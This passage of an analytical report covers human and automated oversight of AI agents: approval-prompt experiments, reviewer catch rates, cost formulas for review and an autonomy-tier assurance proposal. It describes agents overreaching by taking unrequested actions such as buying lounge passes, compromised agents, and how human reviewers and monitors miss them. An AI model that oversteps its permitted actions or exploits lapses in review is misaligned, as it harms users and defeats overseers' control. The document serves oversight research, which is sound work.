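After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but excluding them widened the gap to 25 points. The gap between rules and automated review was less certain, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

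Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. During the day, these rules sent 199 overreach actions to participants, who approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

The rule-writers blocked less overreach than the first group because they approved it more often when the agent asked. If they had approved it as rarely as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than the first group. The preference for "ask" can't explain the whole gap, because the first group also had to decide about every overreach action.

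A selection effect could explain some of this difference, but not all of it. The people most opposed to an action could choose "never" and would then not see a prompt for it, but few did. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 rule-writers saw a prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four are counted as refusals, 54% approved, compared with 32% in the first group. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask them for their reasons.

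In the group with automated review, escalating actions to people lost some of the benefit of good detection. The model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, so 70% of their prompts concerned something they had not asked for, and they still approved 46% of those actions. Blocking everything the model escalated would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the tasks required, including booking the ride to the airport.

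Approving overreach is not always a mistake. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm their flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of overreach. But some approvals contradicted participants' stated wishes. Before the simulated day, Yan asked about examples of these actions, and the rule-writers later approved 24 of the 56 actions that matched a "never" answer. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

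### Why one group caught 14% and the other 60%

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's per-action group |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| Prompts | More than 50 for some testers | 18 |
| Participants | Paid testers in a coding study | People outside the software industry |
| Their main job | Coding | Deciding what the assistant may do |
| What they read | Commands | Plain-language descriptions |
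| What they could lose | Nothing, since the command never ran | Nothing, since the day was simulated |

The number of prompts explains only a small part of the difference. Even early in a session, the testers caught just 17% of dangerous commands. The stakes can't explain much of it either, because neither group had real money or files at risk.

A likelier reason is how common the bad actions were. Someone who has just refused an unwanted insurance policy has reason to read the next prompt carefully, while a tester who has seen thirty harmless commands expects another. Bad actions were also common in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), where half of the requests were malicious. People who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the malicious requests, much closer to Yan's result than to Anthropic's. Hossain and colleagues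 warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

However, people can miss problems even when they are frequent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three tasks each, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Something was wrong in every task, but with only a general warning at the start, just 8.6% of people noticed anything unusual. Participants were concentrating on finishing the work, and many didn't see the warning. The testers also had coding to do, whereas Yan's participants only had to supervise. Whether people are asked to judge the agent probably matters at least as much as how often it misbehaves.

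The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is easy to understand, but a command may not show what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and linked 31 of them to uninformative approval prompts. In one, the agent asked to run a setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. But Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so at least a skilled programmer should have recognised them. It is unclear how many of the testers were skilled programmers, since the article calls them professional testers but its chart caption calls them developers.

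The 13.6% figure is probably the better guide for most agents in actual use. An employee approving two hundred refund requests, one of them fraudulent, has other work to do and little reason to expect trouble, although she has more to lose than a paid tester.

### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice faults in finished work. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one that visibly failed an automatic check, and one that passed the check despite a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee a correct result.

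In one task, the function had to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but a hidden defect made it ignore refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which left a balance above zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed another, which wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall catch rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

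Participants fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. About 92% did some extra checking of the agent's work in each round, but their checks were better in the second, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. One participant said that learning of a failure made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the feedback because every participant saw their results.

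Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether the work was right. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

Many of the checks could not have revealed the defect. In 23 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, participants ran a generic check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they misread it. If a log recorded only whether someone had run a test, all of these cases would look like oversight.

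A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the one-in-11 result comes from only six people.

Participants caught 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure temporarily raised their attention, the catch rate should have later fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%, which is another reason to doubt that explanation. The difference between the two rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but chance probably exaggerates it.

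### Programming skill and experience with agents

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was statistically significant, even though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Experience with agents, measured by how often participants gave AI tools multi-step work, made no detectable difference to how well they fixed defects. With 36 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, so Dissanayake and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit.

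Li and colleagues found no benefit from frequent AI use either, in a much larger sample. Frequent users noticed problems in 8.0% of cases and less frequent users in 10.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. People with advanced technical expertise did slightly worse than the others with every type of warning. The researchers suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output and trusted the process that produced it. This seems to conflict with the finding that programming skill helps, but the tasks were different. Knowing Python helps someone find a fault in a Python function, but it may not help them see that an agent has been misled by a document it read.

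Seeing AI fail may help people notice problems more than using it often does. In the same study, people who had seen AI fail, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of problems, compared with 5.0% for those who had never seen it fail. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how sceptical they were to begin with.

In usage logs, experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, but nobody has shown that they interrupt it at the right moments. A company choosing reviewers should probably look first for people who know the work, such as an employee who understands the returns policy, rather than people with long experience using agents.

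### In defence of human reviewers

The most obvious objection to Anthropic's test is that the paid testers did not own the system they were protecting. A programmer who approves a command to delete a folder might lose a week's work, while a tester loses nothing. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but they may have thought the coding was what counted.

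Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag. It weakens the idea that users catch nearly everything, but it can't show how much auto mode itself reduced harm.

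People may also catch more errors when they review plans than when they review single commands. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, and a plan shows the purpose of the work, not just a single step. But none of the three experiments hid a dangerous step in a plan, so they didn't measure how often reviewers would catch one. In the earlier experiment by He and colleagues, people who could edit plans fixed some and made others worse.

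Asking the user makes sense when a decision depends on what she wants, even if she is poor at spotting danger. A model can recognise that a command would delete a database, but it can't know whether a traveller would like insurance. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice seems at odds with a human catch rate of 13.6%, unless people read more carefully when such requests are rare and obviously important, which the experiment didn't test.

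### Changes to review that have evidence behind them

Giving reviewers more information can help a great deal. Hossain and colleagues studied violations that often can't be seen from the action alone. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier.

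The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt, and each person judged six malicious requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
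| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of arranging it better is less certain. The adjusted improvement was 8 points, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point decline. The better arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either arrangement. The fuller prompts also take longer to review, and someone who handles a hundred requests a day would spend about 28 more minutes with the last version than with the first.

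In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned an agent's record of its work on the web to make it easier to read. In a test with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the researchers' earlier tests, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

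Some evidence suggests that interrupting people helps them catch agents' errors. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a reminder beside every response raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 8.6% to 20%, and an alert that stopped their work when the output looked suspicious raised it to 25%. The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised detection from 10% to 50% when people were looking up an answer on the web, but only from 8% to 15% when they were comparing travel options. These figures are rough because the paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups. People who saw the alert and still missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterward.

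The largest gains came from having software block the action. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues ran an agent through 120 attacks. The agent carried out a forbidden action in 52 of them without their automated monitor and in 6 with it. With the monitor, it completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The agent used a small, older model, and the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions, which real systems may not provide. When parts of that record were missing, the monitor blocked many more harmless tasks. This result and Anthropic's still support using an automated check that can stop an action, and Yan's experiment shows how much protection can be lost when the check only leaves the decision to a person.

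Rules can help if they settle in advance whether an agent may take an action. In Yan's study, "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions without anyone having to pay attention, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. No task needed private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required action. The rule-writers could not have known this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". A shop knows its own refund process much better and could, for example, forbid any refund larger than the original payment.

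The evidence for showing reviewers what they missed is weaker. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the catch rate nearly doubled after participants saw their results. This suggests that planting occasional errors and telling reviewers how they did could keep them alert, as well as measure how many errors they catch. A proper test would need a comparison group that received no results.

Most of the evidence on when agents should ask for confirmation concerns which checkpoints users prefer, and these may not be the ones where they catch the most errors. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation only at the end as the dominant practice, while earlier research cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies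 for agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of strategy had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

Other proposals still need testing on people who review agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks and tracking whether they spend less time on each decision. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who misses more as requests pile up, but the researchers assumed this fatigue, so the simulation can't confirm that fewer requests would improve detection. Rotation has a precedent in radar work, where Mackworth's findings led the air force to shorten operators' shifts. But fresh reviewers may still miss errors, since even Anthropic's testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about five times in six.

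## How to calculate when less review is justified

Reviewing an agent's action makes sense when the review prevents more loss than it costs. To work this out for the online shop's refund agent, the manager needs four numbers:

- *p*, the chance that a refund is harmful, for instance because the shop doesn't owe it
- *d*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *L*, the average loss when a harmful refund goes through
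- *c*, the cost of one review

Without review, the shop loses *p* × *L* on an average refund. A reviewer who stops a share *d* of the harmful ones saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. An older version, the cost-loss model, calls for review whenever *p* exceeds *c* / *L*. It leaves out *d*, so it assumes that the reviewer catches everything. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the cost-loss model to checking AI answers and cites a 1977 paper by Murphy for it.

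The reviewer's wages are only part of *c*. If she spends 90 seconds on each refund and earns £20 an hour, her time costs 50p per refund. If she also wrongly blocks 3% of good refunds, and each mistake costs the shop £10 in complaints and lost custom, that adds 30p. Delay might add another 20p. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workflows in which people check AI drafts, includes the extra waiting that each minute of checking causes for other tasks, so the same review costs more on a busy day.

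### The refund agent

Suppose 0.5% of the agent's refunds are harmful, and each harmful refund costs the shop £400 on average. Without review, the shop loses an average of £2 per refund. Reviewing a refund costs £1.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Loss prevented per refund | Loss remaining | Total cost, including the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | £0 | £2.00 | £2.00 |
| Attentive | 90% | £1.80 | £0.20 | £1.20 |
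| Inattentive | 13.6% | £0.27 | £1.73 | £2.73 |

The lowest catch rate above zero is the one Anthropic measured among its paid testers. Compared with no review, a reviewer with that catch rate costs the shop 73p per refund, while the attentive reviewer saves it 80p.

Without review, the shop would still lose £20,000 on every 10,000 refunds, so it has good reason to look for a better check than the inattentive reviewer. At £1 a review, a reviewer has to catch at least half of the harmful refunds to cover her cost, and one who catches 90% would be worth up to £1.80 a review. The shop could show her more of the customer's history or have a program do the checking. It could also cap the size of refunds, which lowers *L*. If every check costs more than it saves, the shop may be better off without review, but it should then ask whether using the agent is worth losing £2 per refund.

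Few companies know what share of errors their reviewers catch. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring this by planting errors, which the system blocks if a reviewer approves them.

A second reviewer may add very little. If the shop already had an automated reviewer as good as Anthropic's, adding a person like the testers would raise the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. That would save roughly 1p a refund, far less than the £1 that person would cost.

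With fixed numbers, the rule leads to reviewing either every refund or none. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer whose prompt set penalties for checks and errors so that checking every line of a draft was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near 4.5%. In ordinary work, though, nobody can tell the reviewer the error rate.

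Reviewing only some actions can be cheapest when one mistake leads to others. For example, the agent might record a faulty batch of kettles wrongly and then rely on that record for forty more customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. In its low-stakes example, where the harm starts at a third of the cost of a review, people should review about a fifth of actions, whereas the simple rule would have them review none. That share is only an illustration because it depends on an assumed rate at which errors spread.

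*When Should Users Check?* sets confirmation points by weighing the time a confirmation takes against the time needed to diagnose a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 participants, this method cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end.

### How much evidence a low error rate needs

The manager can only estimate *p* from refunds that someone has checked. If she checks 100 and finds nothing wrong, the agent may be excellent or she may have been lucky. When a share *p* of refunds is harmful, the chance that *n* independent refunds are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

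*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/*n* to surgeons reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications. Drug-safety specialists use the same formula for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

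By this formula, 3,000 clean refunds support the claim that fewer than 0.1% are harmful, while 300 support only the claim that fewer than 1% are. (Lonkar gives the exact requirement for 0.1% as 2,995.) If the manager finds one harmful refund, she needs about 4,740 refunds in total to support the 0.1% claim.

A case counts as "clean" only if someone established the right answer. Suppose the 3,000 refunds come from the approval log of an employee who catches 13.6% of harmful refunds and found none in the log. The 0.1% bound then applies only to harmful refunds she would have noticed. Dividing it by 0.136 gives a bound of about 0.74% for all harmful refunds, higher than the 0.5% in the original example. A long record of approvals with no problems found may therefore be very weak evidence.

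If the manager has checked the 3,000 refunds properly, she can put 0.1% into the rule as the error rate. The attentive reviewer now saves 0.001 × 0.9 × £400 = 36p a refund, which is less than the £1 her review costs, so the shop can stop approving ordinary refunds. But if the same agent also pays refunds to trade customers, where a mistake costs £50,000, the reviewer saves £45 on each of these at the same error rate, and the shop should keep the reviewer for those.

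Combining the two formulas shows that dropping a review is justified after roughly 3*dL* / *c* clean cases, which is 1,080 for ordinary refunds and 135,000 for trade refunds. A shop that pays a few trade refunds a week will never collect 135,000 cases, so it should keep having a person approve them however good the agent's record looks. The original 3,000 cases may not count towards that total if few of them were trade refunds.

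An ordinary-looking average can also include a rare large loss. If 1% of harmful refunds cost £50,000 because a fraudster exploits them, and the rest cost £400, *L* rises to £896 and the attentive reviewer saves 81p. If the share is 2%, she saves £1.25 and review is worth its cost again. You can't tell which share is right from a record with no harmful refunds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that it is common with agents for most failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic.

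Some statisticians object to any use of an upper bound in a decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound, 3/*n*, as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of that rate, which also drew on expert opinion, gave 5.3%, so the supposedly conservative figure had made the danger look smaller.

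For the refund agent, the bound at least errs towards more review. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate after a clean record, which is 0.013% for 3,000 refunds. At that rate, the attentive reviewer would save about 5p on an ordinary refund and £6 on a trade refund, so neither decision changes. For losses between about £1,100 and £8,300, the bound justifies review but the best estimate doesn't.

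### Reliability over repeated runs

A shop's two refund agents can both be right 90% of the time and still need different oversight. One might always fail the same tenth of requests, such as those involving the extended returns period, while the other has a one in ten chance of failing any request. Researchers distinguish them with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Over five attempts, the agent with the fixed weakness scores 90% and the erratic one scores 0.9⁵, or 59%. Once the shop has found the fixed weakness, it can send all of those requests to an employee, but it can't do this for the erratic agent because any request might fail.

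Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks, one simulating a customer-service desk. They scored consistency on each task as (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The scale is harsh, since four successes in five runs score only 0.36. Consistency was low in every model, and overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. On the customer-service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

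The customer-service results covered only 26 tasks because the researchers excluded 24 with known errors. Running each task five times gives 130 runs, but still only 26 independent cases. Even if an agent passed every run, the results would show only that it probably fails fewer than 11% of such tasks, which is far too weak to justify dropping review.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) looks at three reasons results vary from run to run: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and changes in the agent's plan. The shop itself can reduce ambiguity by writing a clearer returns policy.

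### Planning a sampled review

Once the shop lets the agent issue ordinary refunds without approval, it can check a random sample of them for new faults. The formula for clean records also gives the sample size. If a new fault affects 1% of refunds, the chance that *n* random checks all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 checks. If the shop checks 5% of refunds, it reaches 299 checks after about 6,000 refunds.

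At 200 refunds a day, that takes 30 days. By then the agent will have made about 60 faulty refunds, costing £24,000 at £400 each. Sampling 20% instead would shorten the wait to about 1,500 refunds and cut the loss to £6,000, but the cost of checking would rise from 5p to 20p per refund. For trade refunds, even a large sample is a poor substitute for approval, since a single mistake can cost £50,000 before anyone checks it.

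The plan also assumes that the person checking the sample recognises every fault in it. If she catches 13.6% of faults, she needs about 2,200 checks, which at 5% sampling means waiting for 44,000 refunds. Checking a few hundred refunds carefully is much better than skimming a few thousand.

### Escalation when the agent is unsure

If an agent can report its uncertainty, the shop can choose which refunds to check before payment. The shop then applies the decision rule to each refund separately, sending it to the attentive reviewer if its chance of being harmful exceeds *c* / (*dL*), which is about 0.28% in the original example.

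*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the cases that nobody reviews:

π × (1 − *R*) / (1 − *b*)

Here π is the overall error rate, *R* is the share of errors the system selects for review, and *b* is the share of all cases it selects. Suppose the refund agent escalates 10% of refunds, including 60% of the harmful ones. The error rate among the rest falls from 0.5% to 0.22%, below the level at which review saves more than it costs. The total cost is £1.02 a refund, compared with £1.20 for reviewing everything. If the agent escalated a random 10%, the cost would be £1.92.

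The saving depends on the agent's confidence scores. They should be calibrated, so that when the agent gives refunds a 99% chance of being right, 99% of them are. They also have to separate good refunds from bad. In the original example, an agent that reported 99.5% confidence in every refund would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which refunds to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but that their ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on the customer-service tasks and not on the other benchmark.

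Lonkar adds that the confidence score must apply to the decision itself. An agent may be rightly certain of the date on a receipt and still be wrong about whether the shop owes the refund.

Poor calibration can waste a lot of reviewers' time. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) estimated the remaining error rate as people reviewed a model's classifications of patients' treatment. With calibrated confidence, the estimate fell to 5% after people had reviewed 56% of the patients. With the model's own stated confidence, they had to review 84% before the estimate fell to 5%, although the actual error rate had reached that level at about 63%.

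Two agents with the same accuracy may therefore need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. For each system, they chose the cheapest escalation policy that met a reliability target, then tested it on cases they had held back. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%, but meeting a 76% target required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

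These are large amounts of review for a small improvement. A perfect reviewer who checked a random 39% of GPT-5.4's answers would raise accuracy to about 83%, so the calculation presumably assumes fallible reviewers or requires a wide statistical margin. A target of 76% would also be far too low for refunds.

When reviewers are short of time, they should take the cases with the largest expected saving, according to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026). These aren't always the least certain cases. A £20 refund with a 2% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 40p, while a £900 refund with a 0.5% chance has an expected loss of £4.50.

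*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers a way to limit the share of errors that escape review, even if the mix of cases changes over time. But it assumes the auditor corrects every error she is shown, so its guarantee would mean little if she were inattentive.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The four numbers affect one another. As the agent improves, *p* falls, but people who rarely see errors tend to catch a smaller share of them, so the value of review falls faster than *p* does. An employee who reviews only escalated refunds will see a higher share of bad ones and may stay more alert.

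A record of 3,000 refunds may contain far fewer than 3,000 independent cases. If the refunds come from 60 batches of goods, and the agent treats every customer in a batch the same way, the shop has closer to 60 cases and a bound of about 5%. Agents that share a model also tend to fail together. Pan, Hong and Xie warn against multiplying their error rates without evidence that the failures are independent. Two agents that each err in 1% of cases might err in almost the same 1%, whereas multiplying the rates would give a joint error in only one case in 10,000.

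The record also covers only a particular agent doing particular work. A new model or tool can suddenly change the error rate, and a record of 3,000 refunds from the spring may not include any returned Christmas gifts.

Past frequency is a poor guide to *p* when people attack the agent. Three thousand cases with honest customers are almost no evidence about whether some unusual message would make the agent pay out, and a fraudster who finds such a message will use it repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues left adversarial attacks out of their tests, so a high score on their measures wouldn't rule out such a message either. A limit on the agent's total refunds per hour would protect the shop better than another thousand error-free cases.

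The rule also relies on averages, so it treats one loss of £50,000 as equal to 125 losses of £400, even though the single loss might close the shop. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on severe losses, and Lonkar sets a maximum rate for each critical kind of error.

Some harm doesn't appear in the shop's accounts. If the agent wrongly refuses a £40 refund and the customer gives up, the shop keeps the money and records no loss. A manager who counted only the shop's losses would find that reviewing refusals is never worth the cost, so she has to include what the customer loses.

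## What evidence and rules would support less human review

The shop's manager can work out when to drop a review because she can check her own refunds. A bank, insurer or regulator that relies on somebody else's agent can't do that, so it needs assurance, meaning independently verifiable evidence that the agent stays within stated limits under stated conditions.

The Agent Reliability Profile is an unusually detailed proposal for such evidence. It is a standard document that records what a company claims about one of its agents and how well anyone has tested the claim. Hsu and colleagues circulated a draft for comment in September 2026. Several of them work with MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US. The draft reports no trials, and no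 company appears to have published a profile since.

### What a profile claims

The proposal is for financial firms, but Hsu and colleagues think other industries could adapt it, so the refund agent can serve as an example. A profile covers a single deployment, which consists of a particular model, the software around it, its tools and permissions, the environment it runs in and the person accountable for it. If the shop ran the agent both in a test system with read-only access and in live use with a payment tool, it would need two profiles.

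The company doesn't claim that the agent is reliable in general. It makes a bounded claim, that the agent works reliably within a scope of four parts:

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻, *C*)

- *T* is the autonomy tier, which describes how much the agent does without a person
- *O* is the operating domain, including the use case, data, customers, country and cost of failure
- *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the actions the agent may and may not take
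- *C* is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps, logs and ways to undo a change

The shop might say that its agent is reliable at tier T2 when it handles British retail customers' claims for damaged goods by reading orders, drafting replies and paying refunds to the original card. An employee approves each payment, and software blocks any payment over £500. The agent must not send money to a different card or deal with trade customers.

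Each part of this claim can be false. The claim about controls is false if the written policy sets a £500 limit but the payment tool would accept £5,000. The claim about the agent's domain is false if the agent answers a trade customer instead of passing her to an employee. The agent must also meet the profile's safety floors. In the draft's example of an agent that examines money-laundering alerts, the agent breaches a floor if it invents a fact in a written report.

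Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record has no side effects, a payment within a cancellation window is partly reversible, and a completed transfer is irreversible. The shop could therefore put its refunds in a milder class by waiting a day before sending the money. Judged by actions alone, an agent that reads files unsupervised is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click, although access to sensitive data can change that.

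### The autonomy tiers

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue | The refund agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but takes no action | Not applicable, because a person does the task | Summarises the returns policy |
| T1 | Helps with one action at a time, when a person asks | The person | Drafts a reply for an employee to edit |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, who stays involved throughout | Prepares a refund and waits for approval |
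| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a set hazard | A person, after a handover | Pays ordinary refunds and escalates unusual ones |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside limits that software enforces | The system, which enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards | Pays within fixed caps and stops itself when something fails |

If a company can't specify an agent's limits, its permitted actions or what happens when it fails, the agent is "unprofiled". The company then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

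Banks have used T4 for years. Their card-fraud systems decline payments within milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to approve each decision.

### Taking the refund agent from T2 to T4

At T2, the shop must show that an employee approves every payment and that her approvals are genuine. She has to see the details of each payment, such as the customer, the card and the amount. The shop also checks its approval log for how long she takes and how often she edits or rejects a refund. If the log shows that she approves reflexively, Hsu and colleagues would class the agent as T3 whatever its settings. A shop can therefore reach T3 by accident, without having tested the handovers that T3 depends on.

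Review times and rejection rates are hard to interpret when an agent is nearly always right, so the shop also plants errors in the employee's queue and blocks any that she approves. If she catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

Even this test may overstate how well she catches bad refunds. At the original error rate of 0.5%, 10,000 refunds include about 50 harmful ones. Planting another 50 doubles how often she sees a bad refund, which may make her more alert than usual. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question whether such tests predict how people handle unusual cases in real work. They also haven't set the catch rate or approval time that would count as genuine review. They want safeguards against using the results to punish staff, which seems wise because a reviewer who fears the test may start rejecting good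 refunds.

To move the agent to T3, the shop must show that ordinary refunds can go unreviewed and that the agent hands over the right cases in time. For the first, the shop needs an error rate from properly checked cases, using the 3/*n* bound. For the second, testers would give the agent claims near and beyond the edge of its domain, contradictory instructions, and messages with hidden commands, and check whether it stops or escalates.

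They would also measure the handover: whether the agent asked for help at the right moment, how long a person took to respond and then to gain competent control, what information reached her, whether the work was preserved, and what the agent did while it waited. If the agent pays one refund a minute and an employee needs 20 minutes to take over, 20 refunds go out in the meantime unless the agent pauses. Hsu and colleagues see this handover as the main risk of T3, because people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged.

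At T4, the shop can't rely on an employee to step in, so it must show that the system itself limits the damage. Testers would try to make the agent pay the wrong card or exceed its cap, and check that software blocks the attempt. They would also cut off the order database halfway through a batch, or cause a similar failure, and check that the agent stops paying, keeps its records, reverses what it can and returns to normal operation.

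Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. That is plausible, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught, but it holds only for harm that the limits can contain. A £500 cap won't stop a mistaken £40 refund, so the shop still needs evidence of a low error rate at T4. The limits do set a maximum loss. If software caps total refunds at £2,000 an hour and the shop would notice a fault within three hours, the fault can cost at most about £6,000, however a fraudster words his message.

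### Who has tested the claim

The same claim can rest on weak or strong evidence, so each profile has a level.

| Level | What happens | Who stands behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Software compiles the profile from the company's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it; nobody runs the agent | The company |
| 2, validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | The company |
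| 3, verified | An independent assessor runs the same tests and signs a report | An outside firm |

Each of the four parts of the claim gets its own level, and the lowest is the level of the whole profile. If an assessor has verified the shop's payment cap but the shop has only asserted that its employee reviews refunds properly, the profile stays at Level 1. This is a good rule because a company could otherwise advertise an expensive test of its software and say little about its reviewers.

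Level 1 takes little effort and is mostly useful as an inventory, though it can expose a conflict, such as a policy that specifies read-only access for an agent whose credentials let it write. Level 2 should reveal controls that are documented but missing from the running system. Level 3 isn't available yet, because nobody has settled who would qualify as an independent assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest.

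A profile may also include a separate benchmark result from a shared test environment with hidden, changing tasks. The result lets people compare agents from different companies, but it doesn't raise the profile's level because the shared environment may differ from the one where the agent works.

### How long a profile lasts

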